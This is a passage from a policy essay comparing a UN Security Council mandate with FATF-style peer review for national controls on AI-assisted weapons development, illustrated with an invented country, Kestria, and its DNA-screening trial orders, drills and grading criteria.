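On 26 June the government let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick quoted in Fortune (2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic made Fable available worldwide the next day. In return, the company agreed to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick said his department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

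The order got results from Anthropic within 18 days. But the government made no demands of other states, so the order does not show that a country would change its laws to regain access to a model.

It does give some idea of the drawbacks. An order against one country would be easier to follow, since a company can refuse addresses and payment cards from that country. Some users would still get around it, as Anthropic found when the virology platform it had banned returned within days. Customers elsewhere would also start looking for suppliers that Washington could not switch off. Some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch" and said the EU needed AI of its own. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, warns that sudden cut-offs push companies and governments towards Chinese models, which are cheaper and nearly as good.

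A listing body could avoid some of this by acting slowly and predictably, as the FATF does when it gives a country a year to fix its problems. Rasser wants a similar range of responses for American developers. A narrow flaw in a model's safeguards would require a patch and monitoring, and only an acute threat would justify an emergency order.

### Trade, investment and insurance

A group of large markets could refuse goods and services made with AI from a listed country, as Trager and colleagues propose. Such a ban would hurt a country with a big software industry, but many countries sell little that depends on AI. Customs officers would also struggle to apply the ban, because they can find out where a machine was built but can't tell from a spreadsheet program whether AI helped to write it. Importers would have no reason to ask unless their own governments threatened a penalty.

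Investment would provide leverage closer to the FATF's, since nearly every country wants it and investors already read country ratings. But investors care about losing money, and weak controls on AI-enabled weapons mostly endanger other people. A biological attack prepared in one country could kill people anywhere, so an investor would not be much safer putting its money in a neighbouring country. Investors might leave if they expected sanctions, but then the pressure would come from the sanctions.

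Insurers could put useful pressure on companies, for example by charging a DNA supplier more, or refusing to cover it, if it did not check its customers. This would work only where courts could make the supplier pay for harm its products caused, and the pressure would fall on the supplier rather than on its government.

### What it would take to copy the banks

| Supply | Do nearly all countries need it? | Do a few suppliers control it? | Do firms run a risk by serving a listed country? |
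|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-border payments | Yes | Yes | Yes, mainly fines |
| Advanced chips | Mostly those with large data centres | Yes, but perhaps not for long | Only if a government bans the sale |
| Cloud computing | Many do | Largely | Only if a law requires checks |
| Closed frontier models | Useful, but replaceable | Yes | Only if a government restricts access |
| Markets for goods made with AI | Mostly software exporters | A few large markets | Only if importers face penalties |
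| Investment and insurance | Yes | Partly | Little, unless courts hold firms liable |

Restricting AI-related supplies would put less pressure on listed countries than restricting payments does, because the private firms that sell those supplies don't face the same risk as banks. Governments could create that risk by requiring cloud providers and DNA suppliers to check orders from listed countries more carefully and fining those that skip the checks, as they do with banks.

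Laboratories and technology companies in the listed country would then face delays and paperwork, and some would complain to their government. The extra checks would also do some good even if that government never reformed, because foreign suppliers have good reason to look harder at orders from a country that does not screen its own buyers. Cutting the country off from accounting software or office assistants would have no such benefit.

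The system could also repeat one of the FATF's mistakes. A supplier might find it cheaper to drop all customers from a listed country than to check them, as some banks did with charities. Scientists in poor countries could lose access to DNA they need for vaccine research. The rules would need to protect ordinary customers from the start.

Premise 5, that governments can build comparable pressure for AI, is therefore plausible only in a limited form. The United States and a few allies could create difficulties for customers in listed countries, but they would have to pass laws first, and the pressure would probably be weaker than the pressure from banks.

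### A listed country could download a model instead

A country that loses access to Claude can switch to an open-weight model. On 3 December 2026 the best one, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about AI research, calculated this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* from benchmark scores published by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

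How far open models lag behind closed ones varies with the test. On cybersecurity, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two Chinese models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. On a broader index of capability, Epoch AI, an American research group, found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. Public tests may overstate the ability of open models. *How far behind are open models?*, which draws on 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with private data.

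Even a ten-month-old model would be good enough for most businesses and ministries, so the threat of losing the newest one is weak. Carrying it out could also make misuse easier. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI tested the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, and the model refused none of them. If a cut-off drove a whole country to such models, its users would lose the safeguards along with the service.

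Pressure through access to computing would remain more effective. Anyone can download Kimi for free, but a country that wants to offer it to millions of people has to buy or rent many chips, so a listed government would still have reason to care about its standing with cloud providers.

This reply does not cover small groups of attackers, who need much less computing power. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) agrees with Western intelligence agencies that nobody can now keep powerful hacking abilities away from malicious users, so organisations should prepare for attacks. The case for keeping biological help away from attackers is stronger, because nobody can patch the human body like software. But advances in open-weight models also make it risky to rely on model safeguards alone. Screening DNA orders works whichever model the buyer consulted, and reviewers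 could grade that screening in any country.

Because nobody can recall an open-weight model, a grade for testing would matter most in the countries where companies develop them, above all China.

### An attacker could work in a well-graded country

Grey-listing puts pressure on governments, but the danger comes from small groups, which can work in countries with excellent grades. The FATF's own record is discouraging. When researchers posed as customers seeking untraceable companies, firms in rich OECD countries were easier to persuade than firms in tax havens. A country can earn a good grade for its controls overall and still have the one careless supplier an attacker needs.

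A Security Council mandate has the same limit, because it also works through national laws. Neither system is certain to stop every attack. But peer review can reduce the number of careless suppliers if assessors look for the worst ones. They could send trial orders for dangerous DNA to every supplier in a country, including small ones, and publish the share that would have shipped it. A country where 19 suppliers refused and one agreed would then get less than full marks.

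Foreign controls also help. If a group in Germany orders from a supplier in another country, that country's checks may catch what German officials missed. That is a reason to want most countries to reach a decent standard, even if no standard can guarantee safety in any one country.

For weapons, one serious failure should be enough to bring a country under closer review, however good its other grades. The FATF considered a similar rule for its own members, who rejected it.

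### Who would press the United States and China?

The countries that could withhold chips, cloud computing and models are largely the ones whose own controls matter most. The United States and China host the leading developers, and an honest assessor would find faults in both countries' controls.

In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary system under which the government can test models for up to 30 days before release. The government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had completed more than 40 evaluations by July. But Rasser estimates that it has roughly 30 staff and spends about a tenth as much as its British counterpart. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 attempted every risky task, which would raise questions about what China requires of developers before they release a model.

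The FATF's record suggests that neither country would be listed. Between 2010 and 2020 the FATF listed 65 jurisdictions, none of them in the G7 and only two, Argentina and Türkiye, in the G20. Twenty-eight of them ranked in the bottom half of the world by economic output. The FATF grey-listed South Africa, another G20 member, in 2023, but none of the 18 jurisdictions still on the grey list after October 2026 is itself a G20 member.

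Some of this is fair, because poor countries often have weaker laws and fewer investigators. But a moderate weakness in a major financial centre can let through more dirty money than a complete failure in a small economy. To address this, FATF members discussed a stricter rule during a review that began in 2019. A single "low" grade among the 11 for effectiveness would have sent a member to the review group, and the member could have joined the grey list if it did not fix the problem within 12 months.

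Under that rule, the United States would have faced monitoring in 2016 over its failure to establish who really owned companies, as would Canada, Austria, China and Saudi Arabia. The United Kingdom and several regional bodies supported the plan, but other members blocked it. They also rejected a proposal to give rules on company ownership more weight in deciding which countries to review.

The FATF's draft procedures for the current round lowered one threshold from 20 poor technical grades to 15. The change is unlikely to affect many large economies, which tend to have good laws but do worse at applying them.

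The FATF decides by consensus, which makes this hard to change. *The participation of low and middle-income countries* (Maslen, 2023) describes each FATF member as having a de facto veto, although in practice stopping a plan seems to take three or four objectors. Most poorer countries take part only through the regional bodies, so they have a limited say in the standards and lack the members' power to block a decision. A powerful member can also bring a case against a country outside the usual rules. The FATF put Pakistan on the grey list in 2018 after the United States nominated it.

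Russia is the hardest case. The FATF suspended its membership in February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but has not put it on the grey list or the black list. The suspension took away Russia's influence within the FATF but, unlike a black-listing, did not come with a request that governments make their banks check Russian customers more closely.

The Security Council protects its most powerful members more openly than the FATF does. Any of the five permanent members can veto sanctions on itself or an ally, and the 1540 Committee doesn't grade countries. The FATF publishes poor grades even for powerful members. In 2016 the United States stayed off the grey list, but the FATF still published its finding that the country did not know who owned many of its companies. A similar AI body would probably publish critical reports on the United States and China but list only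 other countries.

Publicity might still have some effect. Rasser argues that foreign customers would prefer American models if they were rigorously reviewed, so a good grade could help American companies sell abroad. Chinese companies that want foreign customers could seek a good grade for a similar reason. Threats would probably do less. The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, so a bad grade would threaten China with little new.

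The United States and China have begun to talk directly about AI. After a summit in September 2026, Axios reported that the United States had announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents. Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed that some joint guardrails were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

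The incident channel is the most useful of these steps for controlling weapons, because incident reporting is one of the four AI controls. American officials could use it to warn China that someone had stolen a model, or to ask about a Chinese open-weight model that helps with biological weapons. But a private warning is very different from a public grade, and neither government has announced that it will let other countries assess its controls.

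If the two did agree on minimum rules, they would be well placed to press other countries to follow them, as the G7 did with the rules on money laundering. Those countries would then face the FATF's old problem of standards written mainly by the states least likely to be listed for breaking them.

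## The same country under a Council mandate and under peer review

Kestria is an invented country of 20 million people. Foreign companies run three large cloud data centres there and store copies of closed AI models in them. A Kestrian firm makes DNA to order and ships it to 30 countries. Nobody in Kestria trains frontier models, but a university group adapts open-weight biological models and posts the results online.

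Kestria's laws, test results and grades are invented too, but the laws follow a pattern that researchers found in real countries in 2026.

### What such countries have on the books

Schwab and colleagues surveyed 20 jurisdictions without a frontier developer and found 382 relevant provisions in 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills. Only 85 were binding. The EU and Brazil accounted for 44 of those, and ten jurisdictions had no binding provisions of their own.

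| Subject | What the provisions cover or who has the duty | How much is binding |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing severe risks | 46% fall on public authorities and almost as many on AI providers | Ten provisions, in four jurisdictions |
| Testing and verification | Of 136 provisions, 43 fall on organisations that deploy AI, 40 on providers and 30 on national authorities | Six provisions |
| Prohibitions | 90 ban a use of AI, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome | About half of the bans on uses and a fifth of those on capabilities |
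| Reporting serious incidents | Of 27 provisions, nine fall on providers and eight on authorities | Three that reach providers, all from the EU |

Only one of the 127 prohibitions in the survey concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The law covers more than this count shows, because the survey left out defence, national security and the ordinary weapons bans that already apply to people who use AI.

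The weakness on testing is more serious. Ninety of the 136 provisions allow organisations to assess themselves, and most name a kind of test without defining what counts as failing. Only two, from the EU and the UK, call for measuring how much a model adds to what a user could already do, which is the central question for weapons risk. The detailed count includes one legal duty outside the EU for developers to evaluate their models, in South Korea's 2025 framework act on AI, although the study's abstract says there are none.

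Laws are also an imperfect guide to practice. Japan has no binding rules on general-purpose AI, but a Japanese expert told researchers that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". A reviewer who read only statutes would grade Japan too harshly.

The World Internet Conference also tried to measure practice in its November ratings. Its researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, then used the answers to give it a tier from S (the best) to D on each indicator. A country can reach tier B on incident reporting just by having an official channel. Tier A also requires a formal duty to report and public evidence that officials have handled a real incident since 2024. Only five of the 24 countries reached tier A or S on controlling how AI systems are deployed, compared with 16 on setting standards.

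These criteria are a good model for a peer review because they separate having a rule from using it. But a "no" means only that the researchers found no public evidence, so it can be as ambiguous as a blank in the 1540 Committee's matrix. None of the indicators covers DNA order screening.

Reports under the G7's Hiroshima Process would contain even less about Kestria, because they come from organisations that develop advanced AI. Countries can join the Process's group of Friends, and 16 of the 20 jurisdictions in Schwab and colleagues' survey have joined. But half of the 20 have no binding AI provisions of their own, so membership is weak evidence that a country has any controls in place.

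Kestria has a similar mix of rules. Its penal code bans chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, as treaties require, and its data centres must meet a general security standard. Its guideline on testing models is voluntary, and its four-person AI institute can publish findings but can't stop a release. It has no rules on DNA orders.

### Calls to extend Resolution 1540 to AI

Punzi (2024), in *New technologies and AI*, calls for expanding Resolution 1540 to explicitly cover AI's influence on the development and spread of weapons of mass destruction, with guidelines for carrying out the new provisions. Punzi argues that the current text seems to exclude dual-use technology, which has both peaceful and harmful uses, because it covers only things made specifically for weapons.

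The resolution limits "means of delivery" to systems specially designed to carry these weapons. But its export controls also cover technology that could be used to develop the weapons, if a relevant treaty, arrangement or national control list includes it. Kestria could therefore already add a biological design tool to its own control list, but nothing obliges it to do so.

Punzi also discusses the idea that AI-generated propaganda could itself be a weapon of mass destruction. A resolution that adopted this idea would draw the Council into arguments about political speech and would probably lose the support that a narrow rule on weapons might get.

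In *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, Nicolini proposes that the Council either update Resolution 1540 (2004) or pass a separate resolution on emerging technologies. The study covers drones and other AI-enabled weapons, such as those used in Libya, and deliberately excludes AI's help with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. A separate resolution looks safer for the four AI controls, because reopening Resolution 1540 would invite governments to bargain over duties they already have.

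Governments have raised the subject more cautiously. The UAE Mission to the UN told the Council that non-state actors could misuse AI to acquire these weapons. It urged the Council to stay ahead of the problem and asked governments and technology companies to work together on safeguards and monitoring, which is well short of a draft resolution.

### Kestria under a Council mandate

Suppose that in 2027 the Council orders every state to introduce the four AI controls and sets up a committee like the 1540 Committee. The permanent members would probably debate the text among themselves first, as Reaching Critical Will says they did with Resolution 1540. Kestria would have no vote, but the order would bind it from the first day.

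Kestria's foreign ministry has six months to send a report. Its 11 pages, gathered from five ministries, cite the penal code, the data-centre standard and the testing guideline. The committee's experts enter an X on their form for the code and the standard and a question mark for the guideline, and leave the field on DNA orders blank. Kestria agrees to the entries, and the committee puts the form online.

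The blank helps a health official who has wanted to regulate the DNA firm for years. The official takes the form to a cabinet meeting and points out that the Council requires a law. In 2028 parliament passes one that makes the firm check every sequence and every customer, and the blank on the form changes to an X.

After that, the mandate requires very little. Kestria could ask for help with testing models and might get a workshop. If it doesn't ask, no inspector comes. The committee might also be deadlocked, as the 1540 Committee was for much of 2025 and 2026. By 2032 Kestria has a decent law on DNA orders, a testing guideline that is still voluntary, and no outside evidence that the DNA firm's checks work.

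This is a fairly good result for a mandate, and Kestria's neighbours would all have to regulate their DNA firms too.

### Kestria's laws under peer review

Suppose the Council does nothing and a body like the FATF reviews Kestria in 2028 instead. Kestria's parliament passes the same DNA law in a hurry, five months before the assessors arrive. The assessors check 11 criteria.

| Control | Criterion | Does Kestria meet it? |
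|---|---|---|
| Outlaw AI-assisted weapons work | The ban on weapons applies whatever tools a person uses | Yes |
| | Knowingly providing an AI service for weapons work is a crime | No |
| | Police can make an AI company preserve a user's records within a day | Yes |
| Test powerful models | The law requires a weapons-risk test before release, including for adapted models | No, there is only a guideline |
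| | A public body can delay or stop a release | No |
| | Developers can use a recognised foreign laboratory | Yes |
| Screen customers | DNA firms must check every sequence and every customer | Yes |
| | Cloud providers must verify customers who rent large amounts of computing | No |
| | Inspectors can visit suppliers and fine them | Only DNA firms |
| Secure models and report incidents | Anyone who stores a closed model must meet a security standard | Yes |
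| | Companies must report a serious incident within 72 hours or pay a fine | They must report, but there is no deadline or fine |

Using the FATF's scale, the assessors rate Kestria largely compliant on outlawing weapons work, partially compliant on screening and incidents, and non-compliant on testing.

The incident-reporting criterion is demanding by the standards of 2026. Brazil gives its courts 72 hours to report problems with generative AI, and Indian cybersecurity guidelines allow six hours for some incidents. But Schwab and colleagues found only three provisions that set both a deadline and a consequence for missing it. None of the jurisdictions they studied imposed a binding duty to report near misses, so a first set of criteria should probably leave near misses out.

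It is reasonable to apply the testing criteria to Kestria even though it has no frontier developer, because the university group's adapted models could be more dangerous than the originals. Kestria doesn't need a large laboratory of its own to comply, because its law can require the group to use a foreign one.

### Testing what officials and firms do

The assessors also run one practical test for each control.

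| Control | Test | Result | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlaw AI-assisted weapons work | Police get a simulated tip about a user trying to make a nerve agent, and have two days to identify the account and secure its records | They take nine days, because no unit thinks the case is its job | Moderate |
| Test powerful models | The AI institute gets six models and four weeks to find the two that assessors have secretly trained on a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge | It finishes testing two models and finds neither of the altered ones | Low |
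| Screen customers | Assessors use false names to place 20 DNA orders that are harmless but that good screening should stop | The firm stops 17 and ships three | Moderate |
| Secure models and report incidents | A data centre simulates the theft of a foreign company's model on a Friday night | The authorities hear after five days, and nobody tells the foreign company | Low |

The DNA result is the most useful. Kestria passed the same law under the Council's mandate and under peer review, but only the trial orders revealed that the firm's checks let some dangerous-looking orders through. The firm itself may not have known. An invented example can't show how often real reviews would find such faults, but the experiments with shell companies suggest they would find some.

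Before assessors could pose as customers, Kestria's government would have to agree to let them order under false names, without telling the firm when or how. Each order would have to be harmless even if the firm shipped it.

### From the grades to an action plan

The FATF considers the size of a country's financial sector. An AI body could instead give priority to any country that has a DNA supplier, a large data centre or an organisation that releases powerful models. It could then open a case if the country got two "low" grades for effectiveness, or if a supplier shipped even one trial order. Kestria meets both tests.

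Kestria gets a year to improve. Its parliament quickly makes model testing compulsory, gives the institute power to stop releases, and adds a deadline and fines to the rule on incidents. In a second drill, the news of a stolen model reaches both the authorities and the foreign company within 30 hours. The DNA firm now stops 19 of the 20 trial orders. But the institute still has only four staff and again fails to find the altered models. At the end of the year the plenary puts Kestria on the list, with a plan of four items:

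- the DNA firm must stop every trial order in two rounds, six months apart;
- cloud providers must verify their largest customers, and an inspector must visit all three data centres;
- a recognised foreign laboratory must test every model the university group releases for a year;
- companies must meet the 72-hour deadline in two more drills, without warning.

Some of the items take much more effort than others. The DNA firm can buy better software in a few weeks, but the institute is short of specialists. Letting a foreign laboratory do the work is a sensible way around the shortage if the laboratory has time for Kestria.

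How quickly Kestria acts depends on whether other governments make their suppliers check Kestrian orders more carefully, because otherwise it faces little more than embarrassment.

### Success when attacks are rare

Kestria has never had a biological attack, but it probably wouldn't have had one without controls either, so its record doesn't show whether the controls work. Trial orders and drills test the controls directly, but a small number of tests can make a firm look more reliable than it is. A firm that misses a share *p* of dangerous orders will stop *n* in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a firm stops all of 20 trial orders, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 orders without a failure.

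Kestria's first result, three failures in 20, is consistent with a true failure rate anywhere between about 3% and 38%. Assessors could narrow this range by combining several years of orders, as long as the firm hasn't changed its system in between. They should also keep changing the orders, because a firm could learn to recognise the old ones. Even 300 successes would not show how the firm would handle a trick the assessors hadn't thought of.

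Drills have a similar limit, since people may behave better or worse in a real emergency. But they can reveal simple failures, like a police force in which nobody knows who is responsible. Countries already hold joint drills in other fields. The World Internet Conference's report cites Polaris II, a World Health Organization exercise in April 2026 that tested how countries share information and move staff in a health emergency. Of the 24 countries the report rated, only seven had relatively stable arrangements for sharing information on AI risks and holding joint exercises.

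### Results too sensitive to publish

If the assessors published the three orders that Kestria's firm shipped, they would tell attackers what to order and where. The questions in a good test of a model can be dangerous too, because they show which steps in making a weapon are hardest.

The body could publish the grade, the number of trials and the number of failures, but only after the firm had fixed the fault. A small group of cleared reviewers from several countries could see the rest. This would protect the information but somewhat reduce trust, because a government that disliked its grade could call the assessors biased and outsiders couldn't check the claim. The exercise with altered models avoids much of this problem, since the planted knowledge is harmless and the assessors can publish how many models the institute caught.

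### Too few qualified assessors

People who can judge a test of a biological model are scarce, and many of them work for the companies that build the models. It is easier to find a lawyer for Kestria's law and people who have run emergencies for its drills.

Reviewing all 193 UN members every five years would mean about 39 reviews a year. If each review took a team of six and each assessor did two reviews a year, the body would need almost 120 assessors. Reviewing every country yearly would take nearly 600. The specialists could instead concentrate on countries where developers release powerful models, while general assessors handle countries that have only suppliers.

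Schwab and colleagues found evaluation bodies in 11 of the 20 jurisdictions they studied, so potential assessors exist. They did not check whether these bodies have enough staff or money. They also cite research in which independent evaluators said that developers gave them inconsistent access to models, and days rather than weeks to test them. A peer reviewer would need more consistent access and more time.

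### Models that change faster than reviews

If Kestria were reviewed every six years, as in the FATF's cycle, its grade for testing models would be out of date before the next visit, though its grade for criminal law might still be accurate.

A yearly update could be limited to what changes quickly. Kestria would report new laws and model releases, run one unannounced drill and receive one batch of trial orders. Its grade for testing could lapse after a year unless the institute or its foreign partner passed a new exercise. The World Internet Conference published its first ratings in November, using evidence up to 31 August, and plans to report every year. A yearly update based on documents therefore looks feasible, at least for a few dozen countries, though the drills and orders would cost more.

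The criteria also have to remain useful as new models appear. A fixed computing threshold is easy to check but becomes outdated, and governments already disagree on the number. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. South Korea's threshold is ten times higher, and a model must also meet two other conditions. A model between the two thresholds would face extra duties in the EU but not the corresponding ones in South Korea. Criteria based on what a model can do would last longer, but governments would first have to agree on how to measure its capabilities.

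### A short Council duty graded by peers

The two systems could work together, as they already do for asset freezes. The Council would impose a short duty, and a separate body would decide what counts as meeting it. The core of the resolution might read:

All States shall adopt and enforce laws that prohibit the use of AI to develop nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. These laws shall also require tests of models that could significantly help develop such weapons, require suppliers of synthetic DNA and large-scale computing to check their customers, and require companies to secure such models and report serious incidents. All States shall accept regular review of these measures by experts from other States.

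Resolution 1540, as reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, opens by affirming that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons threatens international peace and security. A resolution on AI could build on that finding without declaring AI itself a threat.

The last sentence of the duty is the main addition, because Kestria could no longer avoid a review by not volunteering. The review body would write the criteria, choose its own chair, control its own budget and publish the list. It could then update the criteria every year without a Council vote and keep working when Council members disagreed over other issues.

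Kestria's health official would still have a binding order to show the cabinet, and assessors would still place the trial orders. Foreign governments that told their suppliers to be careful with Kestrian customers could point out that Kestria was failing a duty under the UN Charter, not just the standards of a group it had never joined. In return, Kestria would want help with laboratories and staff. When the Council debated AI in September 2025, developing countries repeatedly said they feared being left behind.

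The main weakness is that the United States and China could each veto the resolution, and neither has shown any sign of wanting foreign experts to grade its controls. Even a statement that took no position on how to govern AI attracted little support on the Council. Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued it on 31 December 2025, and France was the only permanent member among them. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* attributes the statement's careful wording to divisions among UN members over whether the Council should have any role in governing AI.

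The most likely compromise would be to drop compulsory reviews, which would leave a mandate much like Resolution 1540. Willing countries could start the reviews without the Council and ask for its support later. The FATF had been writing standards for 15 years before the Council urged all states to follow them. But until the Council acted, Kestria would have no legal duty to let the assessors in.
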